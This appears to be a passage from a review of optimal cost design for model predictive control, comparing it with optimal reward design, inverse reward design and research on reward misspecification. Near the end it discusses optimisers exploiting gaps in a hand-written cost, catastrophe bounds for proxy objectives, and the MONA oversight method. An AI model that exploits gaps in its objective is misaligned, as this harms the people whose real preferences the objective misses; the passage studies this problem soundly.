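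Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *DiffTune-MPC*, use gradients instead of random sampling to search for cost weights. They compute how the score of an entire rollout changes with the weights, even when the rollout is much longer than a plan. At each step, they solve an auxiliary control problem to find how sensitive the first control is to the weights and to the current state, then carry these sensitivities forward through the dynamics to the next step. They tested the method in simulation on systems including a quadrotor. Like the gradient method of Gros and Zanon, it suits fine adjustment better than sudden switches such as the decision to overtake.

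Rickenbach and colleagues also tested their racing method on hardware, transferring their network from simulation to a 1:28 scale car without retraining it. With a horizon of ten steps, the planner with the hand-designed cost got stuck in the third corner after four seconds, while the planner with the learned cost completed the lap. The learned-cost planner also outperformed the 25-step planner, which they attribute partly to its faster computation. *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC* also uses a 1:28 scale car and scores each set of weights by lap time. Its experiments compare tuning methods, though, and the new method broke the minimum-performance requirement less often than the other methods.

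Jain and colleagues made a slightly different comparison. The real objective in racing is lap time, and the hand-designed cost is a convenient stand-in that rewards progress along the track and penalises straying from its centre line. A learned cost that beats it might be making up for a poor stand-in as well as a short horizon.

### Drivers with different habits

*Optimal Weight Adaptation of Model Predictive Control for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Le and Malikopoulos, 2022) builds on the work of Jain and colleagues and addresses the lack of variety among the other drivers in their experiments. An automated car and a human-driven car approach an intersection without traffic lights. Cautious weights waste time if the human driver tends to give way, and assertive weights are dangerous if the human driver is assertive too, so the automated car adapts its weights to the driver it meets.

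The planner has a horizon of ten steps (two seconds). It models the human driver as minimising a weighted sum of acceleration effort and deviation from the speed limit, plus a shared penalty for closeness. Before deployment, Le and Malikopoulos laid out a 9-by-9 grid of possible weights for the human driver. For each of the 81 driver types, they used Bayesian optimisation to find the best weights for the automated car. They tried 30 candidates per driver type and scored each by its average over 100 simulated crossings, for a total of 243,000 crossings. A Gaussian process then interpolates between the grid points.

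On the road, the car estimates the other driver's weights from the last 20 steps of movement, using inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost function from observed behaviour. It then looks up its own weights.

The experiment compared the tuned weights with an earlier heuristic by the same researchers, which sets the weights according to how much the other driver seems to care about other people's outcomes. In 5,000 test simulations with varied drivers, 99.7% of crossings were safe with the tuned weights and 99.6% with the heuristic. Where both methods were safe, the tuned weights gave a lower combined cost of time and energy in 79% of cases. The average improvement was 20.7%. These results show that searching for weights beats a sensible rule for choosing them, but they don't show whether a surrogate beats the true cost.

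That second comparison would be hard to set up here. The true cost consists of the time taken to leave the intersection, the fuel used according to an engine model, and a large penalty if the cars come within ten metres of each other. The planner's cost has only squared acceleration, squared deviation from the speed limit and a smooth closeness term. No choice of weights reproduces the true cost, so the planner can't be given it. Many practical problems are like this, and the designer has to choose a surrogate anyway.

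The simulated drivers also followed the type of cost function that the planner assumes, which makes their weights easier to infer than those of real people. In *Controller Adaptation via Learning Solutions of Contextual Bayesian Optimization*, Le and Malikopoulos (2024) again learned the weights in simulation, but had the algorithm choose the most informative driver types instead of using a fixed grid. They then used the result in real time on a testbed of scale-model cars, with weights inferred from real human driving.

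### A body with 700 muscles

*Motion Control of High-Dimensional Musculoskeletal Systems with Hierarchical Model-Based Planning* (Wei, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a far more complex system, a simulated human body with 206 joints and 700 muscles. The paper restates the problem of optimal cost design, citing Jain and colleagues. Its planner simulates 64 candidate futures over the next 0.3 seconds to choose a target posture, described by 37 joint positions. A simpler controller then computes what each muscle has to do.

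In one experiment the body had to imitate a football kick. The true cost was the squared error in the position of each body part, and Bayesian optimisation tuned how heavily the planner weighted the different parts. Wei and colleagues report a substantial improvement over the initial weights after 100 iterations, which took about five hours. They point out that deep reinforcement learning could not have evaluated even one cost function in that time, because it must first train a controller. Their reinforcement-learning baseline took at least a day to learn to stand or walk. A planner needs no training, so cost design remains feasible even for a body this complex.

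The same kind of search raised the walking speed of the human model from 0.79 to 1.24 metres per second and that of an ostrich model from 0.90 to 2.08. These gains are weaker evidence for the original claim than they appear. The walking cost that Wei and colleagues started from penalises any departure from 1 metre per second, so a search that rewards speed can produce faster walking simply because it optimises for a different goal. The football kick is closer to a fair test because the search scores the imitation itself, but the comparison is still with the initial weights and not explicitly with the true cost. The planner also had an exact model of the body, and the simulation ran at 20% of real speed for most tasks and 1% for the kick to give the planner more time.

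## How does it relate to reward design and inverse reward design?

The idea of giving an agent a different objective from the designer's own comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Jain and colleagues note that researchers in that field usually call the problem of choosing this objective optimal reward design. Inverse reward design is the problem of inferring what someone wanted from the objective they wrote down.

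### Two jobs for one reward

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, started from the observation that natural selection favors reproductive success, but animals act on hunger, thirst and curiosity. They defined a fitness function that scores an agent's whole life, and defined the optimal reward as the one that gives a particular learning agent the highest average fitness across a range of environments.

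In one test, Singh and colleagues gave an agent 75,000 steps in a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Only eating raised its fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. They tried 3,240 rewards. Every reward that beat the best one based on eating alone also penalised thirst. The best penalty was small, at 0.04 per step. Some other rewards made drinking so attractive that the agent seldom ate.

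Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, turned this into a problem for engineers. A reward normally does two jobs, since it both evaluates the agent's behaviour and guides it. Sorg gives each job its own function. The designer evaluates behaviour with a score U and chooses the agent's reward R from a set $\mathcal R$ by solving

$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal R} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,U(h) \;\big|\; h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\,\big],$$

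where G(R) is the agent with reward R, M is its environment and h is everything that happens when the agent acts there.

The best reward can reverse the designer's preferences. In one of Sorg's experiments, the designer values a fish at 1 and a worm at 0.04, but the agent can catch a fish only by carrying a worm to the pond without eating it. Learning to do this takes about 12,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly favours worms and punishes eating fish, because too little time remains after learning for fishing to be worthwhile. From 26,000 steps onwards, it favours fish and punishes eating worms.

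In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis had already argued that a well-designed reward can make up for an agent's limitations. The thesis tests this on planners. In a small maze, an agent sometimes has to look eight steps ahead to see that a path leads to food. With a shorter horizon, it wanders at random until food comes within range. A reward for actions it has not tried recently makes it search systematically. This reward helped at planning depths between 0 and 8, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have, but not at depth 8 or beyond.

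In another of Sorg's experiments, the planner's model is wrong, as in the crosswind problem. The shortest route to the food crosses a dark room where the agent cannot tell two positions apart. With the designer's reward, the agent keeps entering and leaving the room on the same side and eats 0.014 worms per step. A penalty for visiting places where its predictions fail and a small bonus for exploring raise this to 0.090, about as good as taking the best route around the room. With the same reward in a different maze with a powerful fan, the agent ate 0.078 worms per step, compared with 0.081 for a reward tuned in that maze and 0.034 for the designer's reward.

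OCD-MPC keeps Sorg's formula almost unchanged. The agent G is a K-step planner, U is the negative of the true cost over T steps, and $\mathcal R$ is the set of weights on the driving features. Earlier work mostly dealt with agents that choose from a short list of actions, often in grids, and it found rewards with dynamic programming, tree search or gradients. Jain and colleagues instead study a car with continuous states and controls and a nonconvex planner, and they search for the weights with CMA-ES.

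Sorg's penalty refers to the agent's weakness, which probably explains why it worked in a second maze. The driving features describe the road and the other car but not where the planner tends to fail, so there is less reason to expect one surrogate cost to work well in many situations.

A reward fitted to one agent may also fail with another. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, measured this with a version of the food-and-water grid. They ranked 5,196 rewards by how well a learning agent did with each, then ranked them again after changing the agent's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.07. With one reward, the agent spent 5,000 to 20,000 training steps fed when the discount factor was 0.99, and 87,000 to 102,000 when it was 0.8. Changing the learning algorithm also changed the rankings.

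These figures come from learning agents in a single gridworld, so they don't carry over to MPC. But Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once as a setting of the algorithm, and this advice fits OCD-MPC well. An engineer who changes the horizon or the solver can then discard the surrogate and use the true cost to search for a new one.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

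Inverse reward design (IRD) deals with a designer who makes mistakes. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli et al., 2017) describes Alice, who writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt. She does not think of lava, so her reward gives it an arbitrary value. When the robot later meets lava, it may drive in if it optimizes the reward as written.

They propose that the robot treat the written reward, the proxy, as evidence about what Alice wanted in the setting she had in mind. An IRD problem has five inputs:

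- the set of rewards that Alice might truly have
- a model $\tilde M$ of the training environment for which she wrote the proxy
- the set of proxies she could have written
- a model π of how the robot behaves when given a proxy
- the proxy that she actually wrote

Each reward is a weighted sum of features. Let $w^*$ be the true weights, $\tilde w$ the written ones, ξ a trajectory and φ(ξ) its feature totals. The central assumption is that Alice tends to write proxies that produce good behaviour in training:

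$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(\beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \;\big|\; \xi \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde w, \tilde M)\,\big]\Big).$$

The number β measures her skill. At β = 0 she picks a proxy at random, and a large β means that she nearly always picks one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible set of true weights:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w^\top \tilde\phi\big)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w).$$

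Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature totals when the robot follows the written proxy in training, $P(w)$ is the prior probability of $w$, and $\tilde Z(w)$ is the sum of the same exponential over every proxy Alice could have written. The written weights enter only through $\tilde\phi$, so two proxies that lead to the same behaviour in training give the same posterior over $w$.

Computing $\tilde Z$ exactly would require solving a planning problem for every possible proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead either use a random sample of proxies or pretend that Alice supplied β demonstrations of the behaviour her proxy produces and infer the weights from those.

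The robot then plans cautiously. It draws several weight vectors $w_i$ from the result and chooses the trajectory that does best when every state gets its worst plausible value:

$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi} \sum_{s_t \in \xi} \; \min_i \; w_i^\top \phi(s_t).$$

If the training environments contain no lava, the weight on lava is undetermined. Some of the sampled weight vectors will then penalise lava heavily, and taking the minimum over the samples selects those vectors. Worst-case comparisons depend on where each feature's zero is set, so the robot needs a reference point. In a preliminary test, the average feature values from training worked best as the reference point.

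The main experiment used grid maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass in training, and 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava in testing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. In two simpler versions, the robot's features identified the terrain directly. One tested what happened when the designer forgot about lava. The other used two sensors that always agreed in training, but on lava one indicated grass and the other indicated the target.

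In the two harder versions, the robot received 50 noisy measurements for each cell and had no feature for lava. The intended values were +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The proxy came either from a linear regression on 1,000 examples of terrain or from a classifier trained without examples of lava.

The IRD robot entered lava less often than the literal one in all these tests. The classifier version was hardest for both, because when the classifier mislabels lava as the target, the planner doesn't receive the unfamiliar measurements. However, a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will avoid a pot of gold as well as lava. The method also needs a prior that includes a reward close to the true one, and its simple model of Alice's errors leaves out systematic biases.

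### What a tuned weight reveals

Both methods separate a true objective from a proxy. In OCD-MPC, the designer knows the true cost and searches for a useful proxy, while in IRD the robot sees the proxy and infers the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that optimal reward design is for limited agents, whereas in IRD "the *system designer* is the bounded agent". Jain and colleagues do not discuss IRD, although Dragan is an author of both papers.

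The distinction matters because a deliberately distorted cost can be mistaken for the designer's values. In the merging scenario, the surrogate penalizes collisions less than the true cost does and penalizes being far from the right lane more. These changes help the local solver find the gap behind the other car. Anyone who took the weights as the designer's priorities would conclude that the designer cared little about crashes.

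The slow-car example can illustrate how much an engineer can learn from a tuned weight, though this calculation comes from neither paper. Suppose an engineer finds a five-step planner with a slowness weight of 1.5 and doesn't know the true weight w. As before, any planner weight above 1.2 makes the car change lanes. Over the full 15 steps, the true cost is 15w for staying and 6 for changing lanes, so changing is better whenever w is above 0.4.

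Now apply the IRD formula with β = 1 and suppose that the designer could have written any weight from 0 to 3. Of these weights, 60% make the car change lanes and 40% make it stay. The likelihood of finding the weight 1.5, relative to its highest possible value, is

$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4\,e^{\,6-15w}}.$$

| True weight w | True cost of staying for 15 steps | True cost of changing lanes | Relative likelihood of a written weight of 1.5 |
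|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 6 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 6 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 9 | 6 | 0.97 |
| 1.0 | 15 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 1.5 | 22.5 | 6 | 1.00 |
| 3.0 | 45 | 6 | 1.00 |

The written weight is strong evidence against a true weight w of 0.2, but it doesn't show whether w is 1, 1.5 or 3. If all values of w from 0 to 3 were equally likely beforehand, the probability that w exceeds 0.4 rises from 87% to 98%, while the probability that w is below 1.5 falls only from 50% to 43%.

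Treating 1.5 as the true weight can then cause mistakes elsewhere. Suppose the true weight is 1 and the engineer installs a better planner that looks 15 steps ahead. On a narrower road, each of the two steps of a lane change costs 4, and the slow car turns off after six steps. The true cost is 6 for staying and 8 for changing lanes. With a weight of 1.5, the planner predicts a cost of 9 for staying, so it changes lanes and does worse. The weight was meant to correct for a short horizon, which the planner no longer has.

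Cautious planning would not prevent this mistake. A true weight near 3 is also plausible and would raise the cost of staying to 18, so the worst-case planner changes lanes too. But the inference does show that the engineer needs to find out whether w is above 1.33, the weight at which the two options cost the same. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise expect follow-up questions to the designer to be important.

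The inference also needs the right model of the planner. Suppose the written weight is 1, and the designer has watched the five-step planner follow the slow car for all 15 steps and was satisfied. The true weight is then probably below 0.4. Someone who assumed that the planner looks 15 steps ahead would predict that the car overtakes, and would infer that the true weight is above 0.4. The definition of IRD allows for a short-sighted planner, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a nearly optimal robot in their calculations. Combining the two methods would mean replacing the model of a nearly optimal robot with the MPC planner.

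### If the true cost is wrong

OCD-MPC assumes the true cost is known. Sorg makes the same assumption, but acknowledges that designers often don't fully understand their own preferences. For example, a self-driving car might use the hard shoulder because nobody thought to penalise driving there.

Booth and colleagues found that even specialists make such mistakes in very simple tasks. They asked 30 people with experience or training in reinforcement learning to write a reward for the food-and-water grid. Twenty-five wrote a reward that led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 wrote one that also worked when they were in opposite corners. One failed reward was positive whenever the agent was not thirsty, so if the food was far away, the best strategy was to stay by the water and keep drinking.

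Most participants judged how good each situation was by itself, without considering how the rewards would add up over time. The results support the view behind IRD that a written reward is evidence about a goal, not a reliable definition of it. They also suggest caution about any hand-written C.

A mistake in C can make OCD-MPC harmful. Suppose that overtaking the slow car forces a driver in the next lane to brake hard, which the designer would count as a cost of 12 but forgot to include in C. The surrogate makes the car overtake, which lowers the cost under C from 15 to 6 but raises the real cost from 15 to 6 + 12 = 18. Planning with C over the short horizon had kept the car in its lane, so the omission had no effect. Testing the surrogate on new starting states wouldn't reveal the problem if the tests used the same C.

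Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study an extreme version of this problem. Their agent knows its environment and finds the policy that is best under a fixed proxy $\hat r$, which scores outcomes and not actions. They ask how much information about the true reward $r^*$ the proxy must contain if average performance is to stay above a safety threshold $V^\dagger$. Their first theorem gives a lower bound in bits:

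$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{p}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\big).$$

Here $p$ is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. $\bar V$ and $\bar\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent optimises the best objective chosen without any information about the designer's wishes or the environment. The last factor measures how far the safety threshold lies above that level. With a threshold of 0.5, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2 = 0.01$ and $p = 10^{-6}$, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

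The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one crash is bad reveals nothing about another. Marklund and colleagues relax this by letting similar outcomes share a reward, but the groups of outcomes remain independent. Real preferences have much more structure. A five-step planner with a few weights is also very far from an agent that can find the best policy in the whole environment, so the theorem does not imply disaster for the cars in the OCD-MPC experiments.

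The argument still applies to OCD-MPC in one respect, because the search computes the surrogate from C and a simulator. This makes the robot better at pursuing C without adding any information about what the designer wants. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, a proxy with very little information can be useful if the agent stays close enough to a harmless default policy. They suggest limiting how hard a system optimises or continuing to collect feedback while it operates. For OCD-MPC, the second suggestion would mean having people watch the rollouts of the best candidates and correct C when they see something they dislike.

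Learning the true cost from human judgements would not remove the difficulty. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Lukas, 2025) summarises a mathematical study of how the data used to train a reward model affect the learned reward. In a search like OCD-MPC, a model trained on ordinary drives may be wrong about the unusual ones that the search finds.

MONA, a 2025 method from Google DeepMind, deliberately keeps an agent short-sighted and supplies foresight through an overseer's approval. The comparison with OCD-MPC here is an interpretation that neither group makes. OCD-MPC gets its foresight from scoring whole rollouts under C, so a rollout that exploits a gap in C scores well and influences the surrogate. An overseer who approves actions in advance gives no extra credit for a long-term trick they didn't foresee. However, this makes the agent's foresight depend on the overseer's,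 whereas OCD-MPC can find useful manoeuvres that nobody suggested.
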